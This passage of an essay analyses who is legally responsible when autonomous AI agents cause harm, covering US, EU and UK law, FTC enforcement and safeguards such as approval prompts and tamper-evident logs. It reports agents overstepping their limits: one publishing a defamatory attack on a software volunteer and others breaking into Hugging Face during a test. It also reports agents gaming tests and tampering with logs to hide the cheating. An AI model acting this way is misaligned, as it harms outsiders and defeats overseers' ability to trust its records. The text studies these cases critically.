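Rathbun's operator also learned of the harm and left the agent running for six more days. No attacks on anyone else were reported in that time, but the operator is still to blame for risking one after seeing what the agent could do, and for leaving the article online when they could have taken it down.

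### Guns, dogs, employees and children

One reader of The Shamblog compared the operator's excuse to pulling a trigger without looking. Another thought it was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. The gun comparison fits Karl, who aims a weapon at someone, and an operator who secures an agent so badly that an outsider hijacks it. But a gun doesn't pick its own target, and everyone who buys one knows it can kill. Companies sell agents as assistants, so the comparison is too harsh on Marta.

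A dog acts by itself, but we blame its owner. We also expect more of an owner whose dog has already bitten someone, and the same applies to an operator who learns of the harm and carries on. The comparison fails on scale, because a dog can bite only the people near it, while an agent can write to thousands of strangers. It also fails on stability, because a dog's temperament doesn't usually change overnight, while an agent's behaviour can if somebody edits a line of text or the provider updates the model remotely.

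An operator gives an agent a goal and some discretion, much as an employer does with an employee. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that websites should normally admit an authorised agent because it is merely the user's means of exercising a right they already have. Their argument is about access rather than blame, but an operator who relies on it to get an agent onto a site can hardly claim that the agent was acting independently when it misbehaves there.

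But employees can refuse an order, fear for their jobs and take some of the blame. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whose work Shapira and colleagues summarise, points out that agents lack the mechanisms that keep human representatives loyal. An operator therefore has more reason than an employer to check the agent's work, and has no subordinate who can share the blame.

Parents have a duty to supervise their children and can be at fault for failing to. But they also have to allow some mistakes for the child's own sake, because the child will eventually make independent decisions. An operator has no such reason to let an agent learn by insulting people. The officer with the child soldier is a better comparison, because the officer puts the child in that position for the officer's own purposes.

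### When the default settings invite the harm

Operators rarely write everything an agent runs on. Rathbun's configuration file, for example, mixed OpenClaw's default text with lines the operator probably wrote. The provider and the operator can each blame the other's contribution, which *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) calls "mutual deflection".

Some writers put most of the responsibility on the user. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, argues that users remain responsible for an agent's foreseeable actions and can never pass all of that responsibility to the model's provider or the toolmaker. It assumes that neither the model nor the tools contain a backdoor or hidden malicious instructions. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces causes rather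 than blame. It holds the agent software, which sits between the model and the tools, responsible for accepting even inappropriate suggestions from the model. Software can't be blamed, so this points to the people who designed and configured it.

A provider often knows more about the risk than any single operator. Suppose a default setting leads to harassment in one of every 10,000 installations. A single operator will almost certainly never see it. A provider with a million users should expect about 100 cases, and after the first few complaints it can no longer call the next one unforeseeable. Even Matthias, who thought manufacturers could escape responsibility for a learning machine's particular actions, conceded in a footnote that they might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers.

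A provider's fault reduces the operator's blame when it limited what the operator could know or control. The reduction isn't automatic, because blame isn't a fixed amount that the two have to divide. An operator who accepts a default that the provider describes as safe has a good excuse the first time it causes harm, and most of the blame belongs to the provider. The excuse is much weaker if the operator read a clear warning and turned off the approval prompts anyway. If the default was dangerous and the operator made it worse, both may deserve a lot of blame.

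The provider may also be easier to hold to account. Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable* that a large company is easier to identify and pressure than anonymous people online, and that its products are easier to change. This is a fair point about Meta, which could change Muse's default permissions for everyone. It is less true of OpenClaw, because the project can publish a safer default file but can't make existing users replace the old one.

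## What the law does with the malfunction claim

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed somebody from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316.

The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, which covers nearly everyone who might make a malfunction claim. A provider develops an agent, a hobbyist who edits OpenClaw's code modifies one, and an ordinary operator uses one. The law makes no exception for individuals or free software, and its definition of AI is also broad. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the definition to cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models.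 The law doesn't apply to criminal prosecutions.

The final text of AB 316 explicitly lets defendants still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and other people's share of the fault. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee described in June 2025 contained only the ban on the defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, that feared courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about the AI.

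The exceptions leave defendants more room to argue than the Assembly committee seems to have expected. Its analysis describes the bill as an attempt to bar the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably. Under the final text, the careful version of Marta, the invented baker whose agent wrote eleven fake reviews of a rival, can't tell a jury that the agent acted by itself, but she can say that nobody would have expected an agent with orders to reply politely on her own page to write about the bakery across the road. This second argument is about how careful she was, and she would need her settings and instructions to support it. Judges will have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments.

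The law was largely a precaution. California's Assembly committee called the excuse a theoretical defence that apparently nobody had used in the state, and its Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully. A lawsuit that began on 29 September 2026 may test the rule. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group wants an injunction rather than damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

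Under an earlier, narrower rule in Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, a business that breaks the state's consumer-protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or did the act. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the proposed federal AI LEAD Act would make those who deploy an AI system liable if they substantially modify it or intentionally misuse it. An operator who kept the default settings and gave a careless instruction might have done neither.

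### Why losing the excuse doesn't lose the case

AB 316 removes one possible defense, but the plaintiff still has to prove the claim. For negligence, which covers harm caused by carelessness, this means showing that the defendant had a duty to take care and caused the injury by breaching it.

If the rival baker sues Marta, he has to show that she set up or supervised her agent carelessly. He also has to show that he lost customers because of the reviews and not for another reason, such as the café that opened next door the same month. If he can't show both, he loses, even if Marta offers no excuse.

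TechNet told the Assembly committee that the bill risked creating strict liability, or liability regardless of fault. The committee disagreed, and the bill's text supports the committee's view. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, pointed out that the bill doesn't make a case easier to prove and would have liked a law that did.

Suing also lets the target demand the agent's audit log, which may help more than the ban. Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and the log would normally be among them. If an operator deliberately destroys the log, a California jury may infer that its contents were unfavourable to the operator. The earlier calculation about Marta's deleted logs used the same reasoning.

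### What the operator must have had in mind

The mental element of a legal claim is what the person must have intended, known or disregarded. It varies from one legal claim to another, so saying that the agent malfunctioned can defeat some claims but not others.

Negligence doesn't require bad intent. People breach their duty when their conduct creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, so an operator can be liable for failing to consider what an agent might do. But a negligence claim over insults is hard to win, because California courts generally don't compensate people for distress alone when the cause was carelessness, unless the defendant owed them a particular duty, as a doctor does to a patient.

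The target of a false article would usually sue instead for defamation, which covers false statements of fact that reach other people and damage somebody's reputation. The Assembly committee lists defamation among the intentional wrongs, but a private person doesn't have to prove an intention to harm. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the US Supreme Court let each state choose the standard for private people as long as it required some fault. California requires negligence, such as failing to take reasonable care over whether the statement was true. Publication can be negligent too, as when someone carelessly lets a private letter reach strangers.

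Defamation is much harder for public figures to prove, because they must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. This standard is awkward to apply to agents, since an operator who never reads the agent's articles has no doubts about them. Courts do count a deliberate effort to avoid the truth, but a simple failure to check isn't enough.

Stalking and harassment offences usually require repeated conduct and a purpose. California's stalking law requires a credible threat intended to put the victim in fear. The federal cyberstalking law can apply without a threat, if somebody repeatedly uses electronic communications with the intention of harassing or intimidating a person and causes substantial emotional distress. Karl, the invented operator who has his agent insult a former colleague every evening, clearly has that intention, even though the agent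 picks the words. An operator whose agent starts harassing a customer without being told to lacks that intention. Finding out about the harassment isn't quite the same as wanting it, but if she lets it continue, a prosecutor could use that as evidence of intent.

The leading case on threats is Counterman v. Colorado (2023). Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and made new accounts when she blocked him. Colorado's courts convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The US Supreme Court ruled that this wasn't enough, and that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threats of violence.

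That test assumes the speaker knows what the words are. An operator who has read two of an agent's threats and leaves it running fits the definition of recklessness well. One who set the agent up badly and never checked its output may not, because nobody can consciously disregard a risk they haven't noticed. Prosecutors can partly answer this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing something if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. An operator who turned off notifications after a complaint might meet that standard, but one who turned them off on the first day to save time probably wouldn't.

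### Ohm's testimony on hacking

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the same problem about hacking at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026 (listed in Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, 2026, *Rogue AI*). He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the Hugging Face incident. He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

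But no employee did those things. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without permission, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's view that criminal law has a role but may not reach far, because prosecutors must prove intent and lawmakers wrote that requirement with people in mind. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, had asked in August whether a company could be liable under the act when the intruder was an autonomous agent. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law rests on the assumption that a human intended the break-in.

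Practitioners disagree about how much this matters. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he wouldn't rely on the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, thought only the first company whose agents broke into something could claim not to have known they might. After several incidents, in his view, the next company has acted at least knowingly.

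Kajunju's argument works better for negligence or recklessness than for this statute. A company can know that its agents sometimes break into websites without knowing that one of them is breaking into a particular website at a given moment. The same distinction would help an operator accused of harassment, who may know from news reports that agents occasionally attack people but not know that their own agent has started doing so.

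Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to lower the threshold for liability when AI agents hack. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that their bill would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. Hawley described the standard for users as "reckless deployment", according to Roll Call. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

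Neither the bill nor most of Ohm's proposals would cover an agent that only insults people or posts fake reviews. Ohm wants strict liability where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested letting victims of an agent's cyberattack sue its developers and deployers. For lesser harms, Ohm pointed to state negligence law and consumer-protection law, which he thinks are flexible enough to cover new situations.

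### The matplotlib attack under California law

If California law applied to the article that the agent Rathbun published about the matplotlib volunteer Scott Shambaugh, and Shambaugh knew who the operator was, his best claim would be defamation. Whoever had written the article, he would first have to separate its false statements of fact from its opinions. A court would probably treat the remarks about his insecurity and his "little fiefdom" as opinion, which isn't defamatory. He would have a stronger claim over the details that the agent invented and presented as fact, provided they were damaging.

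Suppose the operator had typed, "Write a post attacking this guy and publish it." The operator would then have published the article on purpose, and Shambaugh would only need to show carelessness about the truth. Publishing a model's claims about a named person without checking them is careless, since models are well known for making things up. The operator might reply that the agent added the false details without being told to. AB 316 bars that defence, which would be weak even without the statute.

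The operator could also argue that Shambaugh was a public figure, at least in arguments about matplotlib, because so many people use it. Maintaining popular software as a volunteer probably doesn't make someone a public figure, but if a judge disagreed, the order to attack him wouldn't be enough, because it would show that the operator wanted to hurt him, not that the operator doubted what was published about him.

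The operator's own account, in which the set-up encouraged the attack but nobody ordered it, is harder to judge. AB 316 rules out the obvious defence, that the agent wrote the article by itself. The operator could still argue that nobody would have foreseen the article. The configuration file was fairly tame, and in February 2026 few people had heard of an agent doing anything similar.

Shambaugh could answer that the file included an instruction not to stand down, that the operator wanted the agent to write about its dealings on GitHub, and that reading each post before publication would have taken a few minutes. A jury could reasonably find that the operator was negligent in letting such an agent publish posts nobody had read. It could also reasonably find that a quarrelsome comment was foreseeable but a researched attack on a man's character was not. Shambaugh's claim seems plausible but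 far from certain to succeed.

The operator's conduct after the article was published may be the stronger part of the case. The operator told the agent to "act more professional", which shows they knew that people were reacting badly, but the article stayed up. In Hellar v. Bianco (1952), somebody had written a defamatory message about a woman on the wall of a tavern's toilet, and her husband asked the bartender to remove it. A California appeal court held that the owners could be liable for knowingly leaving it there after a reasonable chance to remove it. If a court applied the same principle to a blog, it would matter much less who had written the article. The operator also had far more control over the blog than a tavern owner has over graffiti.

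Shambaugh would have no realistic case for stalking or threats, whether the agent malfunctioned or its operator ordered the posts. The agent published one article and a follow-up and didn't threaten violence, so its conduct wouldn't meet the requirements of those laws.

Shambaugh might also decide that suing wasn't worth it. There is no evidence that the article cost him a job, so any award could be small. California also lets defendants ask a judge early on to throw out weak lawsuits over public speech. If the operator won that motion, Shambaugh would have to pay the operator's legal fees.

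### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law in the United States, generally doesn't have to prove that a business meant to deceive anyone. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also dismissed the malfunction claim. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. He promised to keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Ferguson said that in many of these cases, companies had announced that their agents escaped their control, while the audit trails showed that somebody had instructed them. He said the person who used the tool ought to "suffer the consequences of his conduct".

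Testimony at the Senate hearing five days later only partly fits Ferguson's hammer comparison. Chris Painter, the president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that roughly 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Somebody had certainly told the agents to do hacking exercises. But according to Painter, they also worked out ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs, which a hammer can't do. Ferguson could drop the comparison and keep his conclusion, since a company can be responsible for running a dangerous test carelessly.

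The FTC's investigation became public on 30 September. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the commission planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which the two companies had used to investigate their own incidents. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan predicts that, to survive the FTC's scrutiny, businesses will need detailed records of who authorised each task and what limits applied. The reported investigation concerns AI companies, and there is no sign that it extends to people who misuse Muse or OpenClaw.

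An earlier case, closer to fake engagement, involved Rytr, whose AI writing tool could turn a few words into a detailed customer review. In 2024 the FTC ordered Rytr to stop offering a review-writing service. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, arguing that the FTC was stretching its powers by penalising the maker of a general tool because other people might use it to deceive. The commission withdrew the order in December 2025, with Ferguson in charge.

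His two positions are more consistent than they look, because in both he blames whoever uses the tool. OpenAI was the user as well as the maker when it ran its own agents in a test, whereas Rytr only supplied software to others. For fake reviews, this approach would lead the FTC to pursue the business that wants them rather than the company whose model writes them. The approach is harder to defend when the agent chooses the method, because its provider has some influence over whether the agent commits fraud when told to "improve my ratings".

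The FTC withdrew the Rytr order, but its rule on reviews, in force since October 2024, still applies. The rule forbids businesses to create or sell reviews by customers who don't exist. It also forbids buying or selling fake followers and views for a commercial purpose, if the buyer or seller knew or should have known they were fake. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, so eleven fake reviews could in theory cost Marta more than half a million dollars.

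To impose a penalty, though, a court must find that Marta knew she was breaking the rule, or that the circumstances made it obvious. If she told her agent to do "whatever it took", she is in some danger of a penalty. If she gave it narrow instructions and left every approval prompt on, she has a good defense, although the FTC might still order her to stop. The FTC can obtain orders against commercial email that has misleading subject lines or goes to people who have opted out, without proving anything about the sender's state of mind.

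All of this applies only to commerce. The iLands agents were selling services, so consumer law could cover them, but Rathbun's operator called the project a social experiment and sold nothing. The FTC also has no role when a man has an agent harass a former colleague, or when a political campaign fills a broadcaster's page with hostile comments.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known attempt to blame an AI in court is Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required people to apply before they flew. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

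Air Canada may not have argued outright that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A BBC article that California's Senate committee quoted attributes that claim to the airline, but the passage of the decision in the Assembly committee's analysis reads, "In effect, Air Canada suggests". The phrase therefore seems to be the tribunal's summary of a vaguer argument. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

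The tribunal deals with small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt was also a customer relying on Air Canada's own website, so he had a closer relationship with the company than a stranger has with the operator of an agent that insults him. The tribunal's reasoning applies most easily to agents that use their operators' own accounts. When Muse told a buyer "Yep, I'm here!" from Matt Robb's Facebook account, the buyer had just as much reason to believe the message was Robb's as Moffatt had to believe the chatbot's answer was Air Canada's.

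### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have helped people harmed by AI prove that somebody was at fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims against careless operators still depend mainly on each country's own law.

The EU's updated rules on defective products, which member states must bring into force by 9 December 2026, make manufacturers of software, including AI, liable for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. The rules would do little for the target of a smear, because they cover injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not a damaged reputation. They also exempt free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

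Data-protection law may be more useful. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides why and how to use someone's personal data must compensate that person for harm caused by a breach of the regulation, unless they can prove that they were in no way responsible. Someone who blames a malfunction therefore bears the burden of proof. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a German lawyer who kept getting adverts from a legal database company, juris, after he had objected. The company blamed an employee for not following instructions, and the court held that this wasn't enough to escape liability. Blaming an AI agent probably wouldn't be enough either. The regulation doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, but that exception generally doesn't protect someone who posts about another person on the open internet.

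The UK has kept similar data-protection rules, and a defendant's state of mind also matters less in English law than in American law. A person who sues for defamation in England must show serious harm to their reputation but doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless about the truth. A publisher who says the statement was true has to prove it.

The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 similarly applies to people who know, or ought to know, that their course of conduct amounts to harassment. Two occasions can be enough for a course of conduct, and people ought to know it is harassment if a reasonable person with the same information would think so. An operator who had seen two abusive messages and left the agent running couldn't rely on a sincere belief that the abuse would stop. A court would still have to accept that the agent's messages were the operator's own conduct, which is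 easy in Karl's case and harder if the operator had seen none of the messages.

### When the operator is anonymous

None of these rules help much until the target knows whom to sue. In the United States, a target can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then ask the court to make platforms and internet companies hand over identifying records. Anonymous speech has constitutional protection, so a California court will first want evidence that the target has a genuine case. For defamation, the target must show the statements and some proof that they are false, but doesn't yet need to know whether a person or an agent wrote them.

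English courts can make similar disclosure orders against companies that have become mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing. When the conduct may be criminal, the police can seek the records at no cost to the victim, but only if they decide to investigate.

Suing the platform instead rarely works in the United States. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. In Hassell v. Bird (2018), California's Supreme Court ruled that the review site Yelp didn't have to remove reviews even though a lower court had found them defamatory. Sexual images are an exception. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from a person who appears in them without consent. In the EU, platforms must give people a way to report illegal content and handle those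 reports carefully, whether or not anyone has identified the author.

A target should save copies of everything straight away, with dates and addresses, and ask the platform in writing to preserve the account's records, because companies may delete login data after a few months. An operator who rents a server and uses several models leaves payment details or network addresses with several companies, and any one company's records might be enough to identify them. But getting those records may require a separate court order for each company, and an operator who paid anonymously and hid their connection may never be found.

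California gives people one year to sue for defamation, and not knowing who published a statement generally doesn't extend that deadline. For an article published in February 2026, the year ends in February 2027.

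## Ways to keep a person answerable for an agent

A target can lose a good case over an agent's posts because nobody can identify the operator or because nobody kept a record of the operator's instructions. Providers and platforms can reduce both problems before any harm occurs. They can also prevent some harmful posts, most simply by having a person read posts before they go up.

### Approval before publication

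Under an approval rule, the agent drafts a post or message and the software holds it until the operator approves it. If a careless set-up, a hijacker or the agent's own unforeseeable behaviour produced a harmful draft, the operator can stop it. An operator who wants to hurt somebody will approve the draft, but the audit log then records the approval, which makes a later malfunction claim easy to disprove.

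Muse and Dots ask for approval before some actions. OpenClaw lets the operator decide whether the agent has to ask, and the operator of Rathbun, the agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer Scott Shambaugh, chose not to require it.

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions works only if the person reads the requests. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start doing so reflexively. Suppose an agent sends 100 messages a day, and three of them go to strangers or mention somebody by name. An operator who has to approve all 100 will probably skim them, but one who has to approve only those three can read them properly. A good rule would therefore require approval only for the acts most likely to hurt an outsider, such as a public post about a named person or a message that contains a home address.

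Standing permissions also weaken the rule. Muse used one to arrange a sale for Matt Robb, who had expected to be asked again before anyone visited, according to EconoTimes. Muse's users can limit a permission to a single task, transaction or period, but this helps only if they choose to do so, and a broad permission saves them more trouble.

### Limits on volume

A volume limit caps how many messages or posts an account can send in a given time. The platform can enforce it without knowing why the messages are being sent, so the limit reduces the damage under all five explanations, but it doesn't help decide which one is true.

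Such limits are much older than agents. Gmail limits a personal account to about 500 emails a day. Since 2023, Instagram has let people send only one message to someone who doesn't follow them until that person accepts the conversation.

A spammer can get around a cap by using more accounts. If each account can write to 20 strangers a day, sending 10,000 messages takes 500 days with one account, but a spammer with 500 accounts can do it in a day. The cap is still worth having because accounts cost money.

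It does much less against harassment. Karl, the invented operator whose agent insults a former colleague every evening, needs only one message a day, and Rathbun did most of its damage with one article. A limit on messages to the same person would work better against Karl. If a platform blocked a third message to anyone who hadn't answered the first two, the colleague would hear from that account only twice. But the rule would also block legitimate messages, such as a neighbour's third attempt to report a burst pipe.

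### Labels and the laws that require them

A label tells readers that an agent runs an account or wrote a message. If the buyer who waited outside Robb's building had known that software was answering, he might have asked to hear from the seller before setting off with his family.

Discord and Slack automatically label accounts that programs run through their official interfaces, while Mastodon and X let owners label automated accounts themselves. An agent that works through a web browser, logged in as its operator, usually has no label unless somebody adds one.

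A label that marks a message as an agent's can't show whether someone told the agent to write it or the agent malfunctioned. Someone can also write abuse by hand and add the label to blame an agent.

Operators who label their agents honestly also risk having them banned. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new pages. According to Pattison and colleagues, volunteers soon noticed it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. The ban was reasonable, since a few hundred such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check new pages. But an operator who expects a ban has a reason not to disclose the next agent.

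The law can discourage concealment by penalising it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this is already obvious. The duty also covers free open-source software. Companies that break it risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate duty to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content has a later deadline for systems already on the market.

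As worded, the rule seems to protect the buyer in an online sale as well as the person who set up the agent. However, it is the provider who must design the notice, and the Act's separate duties for users of AI systems exclude people who use them for purely personal purposes. It is therefore unclear whether a hobbyist who deletes the notice from an agent's configuration file breaks any rule.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, applies directly to the bot's operator, but its scope is narrow. It forbids passing off a bot as a person to someone in California in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so sell them something or influence their vote. Clearly disclosing the bot is enough to comply. The law covers only sites with at least 10 million monthly American visitors and doesn't require those sites to look for bots.

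It also defines a bot as an account whose activity comes almost entirely from software. The eleven fake customer accounts that Marta's agent created and ran to attack a rival bakery would fit that definition. Robb's Facebook account probably wouldn't, because he also uses it himself. Karl's insults fall outside the law because he isn't selling anything or seeking votes.

### Identifiers that lead to an operator

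Even when an agent is accurately labelled, its target can't tell from the label whose agent it is. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify both themselves and the person who authorised them, and they think existing login standards could support this.

In one possible scheme, a user named Marta signs in with her agent's provider, which checks who she is and gives the agent a signed digital credential. The credential carries a number instead of Marta's name. When the agent visits a review site, the site checks the signature and learns which provider vouches for the agent, what the agent may do and when the permission ends. After a complaint, the site can block every agent with that number, and a court can order the provider to reveal whose number it is.

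Pattison and colleagues accept something similar for places where people may take part anonymously. By default, an agent there would show that somebody had authorised it, but not who.

With an identifier, Shambaugh wouldn't have had to ask publicly for Rathbun's operator to come forward, but it wouldn't have shown what the operator asked the agent to do. It also wouldn't reliably expose a human posing as an agent, because a person with access to the credential could use it too.

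Adoption has started with payments, where Visa and Mastercard have both launched schemes to identify AI agents that shop on a cardholder's behalf. A social network loses very little when an agent insults someone, so it has less incentive to identify agents than a card company, which loses money when an agent places a fraudulent order.

But an OpenClaw operator can leave the credential out. To discourage this, platforms would have to treat unidentified agents worse than identified ones, which they can do only if they recognise an unidentified agent. An agent that uses its operator's login and browses at a human pace may look just like the operator.

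### Proof that a real person holds the account

Platforms can rely less on detection if they ask account holders to prove their identity or prove that they are human. LinkedIn gives a badge to members who verify their identity. World, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises and issues a credential meant to show that the holder is a unique human without revealing their name.

Such checks are most useful against fake engagement. If a review site accepted one account per verified person, Marta's agent could post one fake review instead of eleven, unless she borrowed ten friends' accounts. The checks don't stop someone from harassing people under their own name. They also can't show who is using an account, because a person can pass the check and then hand the account to an agent or sell it to a spammer.

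Identity checks are a heavy burden on people with good reasons to hide their names, including some targets of harassment. An employee who reports a dangerous workplace or a woman avoiding a violent former husband may stop posting if a company holds a copy of her passport. Even if the company promises to keep the documents safe, they could leak if its security is weak.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down the following year and found no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. People had to write fake comments themselves at the time, so verification might help more now that language models can write them, but the danger to people who need anonymity is no smaller.

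Credentials that prove someone is a unique person without revealing their name would reduce that danger, but they require trust in whoever issues them. Regulators in Spain and Hong Kong, among others, have ordered World, which issues such credentials, to stop collecting iris scans. A platform could also ask for proof only when an account behaves suspiciously. This would leave most anonymous users alone, but the result would depend on how well the platform recognizes suspicious behavior.

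### Logs that the operator can't rewrite

An audit log shows what an operator told an agent to do, which none of these checks reveals. It is usually enough to tell the five explanations apart, provided the person under suspicion can't edit it. The provider, or a company with no stake in the dispute, could keep a copy.

Muse keeps a complete record of its actions, but Meta offers that record to the user, not to the user's target. Meta also plans a version that it can't see into, and only the user will hold the key.

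Outsiders can help detect edits to a log without seeing its contents. Software can turn any file into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters even a comma. An agent could send a hash of its log to an outside company every hour. In a dispute, the operator would hand over the log, and an investigator would recalculate the hashes and compare them with the stored ones, which wouldn't match if the log had been edited since.

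The operator could still delete the log but could no longer claim it had never existed, and the deletion would count against the operator, as it did against Marta. Meta's launch description of Muse mentions no such safeguard. An operator who runs everything at home could also change the software so that it never logged certain instructions.

Logs also contain other people's messages. Borges and Gill argue that people don't agree to let an agent process and store what they write just by accepting it in a group chat. A law that made operators keep complete logs for years would extend this problem to everyone who exchanges a message with an agent.

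Regulators have begun with the product rather than individual disputes. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme when Muse launched in Britain in November, according to the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) from the ICO, the data-protection regulator. The scheme covers the technology, user experience and user feedback. It might reveal a bad default setting, but it won't help a target find out whether a particular user ordered an attack.

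### What the terms of service do

A contract can make the claim of a malfunction irrelevant, at least between the company and its customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users "responsible for actions [Dots] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing what the agent sends. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) had already banned the use of an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, to "defraud, scam, spam, or mislead others".

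Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, changed its terms in March 2026, days after Meta bought it. According to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, the new terms make users "solely responsible" for their agents, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise". Digital Today adds that they give agents no legal rights. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, found a similar clause at the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, under which a user who gives an agent the login details is "fully responsible for all actions taken by such AI Agent".

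GitHub's terms, which already covered Rathbun, allow a "machine account" if a human sets it up, accepts the terms for it and takes responsibility for its actions. That rule did not prevent the attack on Shambaugh or reveal to him who the human was.

The terms for Muse, Meta's AI agent, depend on the country. Meta will be liable for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK than in the United States, according to Bambridge (2026) in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more liability*. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reports that Meta revised the British terms in talks with the competition regulator, which didn't give details of the changes. The software is much the same in both countries, so how much responsibility falls on the user depends a good deal on bargaining and consumer law.

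These clauses let a platform suspend an account without deciding which of the five explanations is true. They don't give the target a right to compensation, because the target isn't a party to the contract. Compensation depends on the general law, which in California already excludes a defense that rests only on the claim that the AI acted autonomously. The clauses also put the risk on the user even when the provider's default settings made the harm likely, and a user who has accepted all responsibility in the contract may still have very little control over the agent.

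### Real people who lose their accounts

Strict enforcement of such terms also punishes people who have done nothing wrong. In March 2026 Meta told Camille Hanson that it would delete her Facebook and Instagram accounts for fraud and deception. She and her husband used the accounts, which had nearly a million followers, to run an English-teaching business from Portugal. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review.

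Constantin, who retells the case from the New York Times, reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The petition doesn't show how many bans were mistaken, since people can sign in sympathy and some of those who complain may have broken the rules. A Meta spokesman said that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Even if both statements are right, the new tools still make 87% as many mistakes as the staff.

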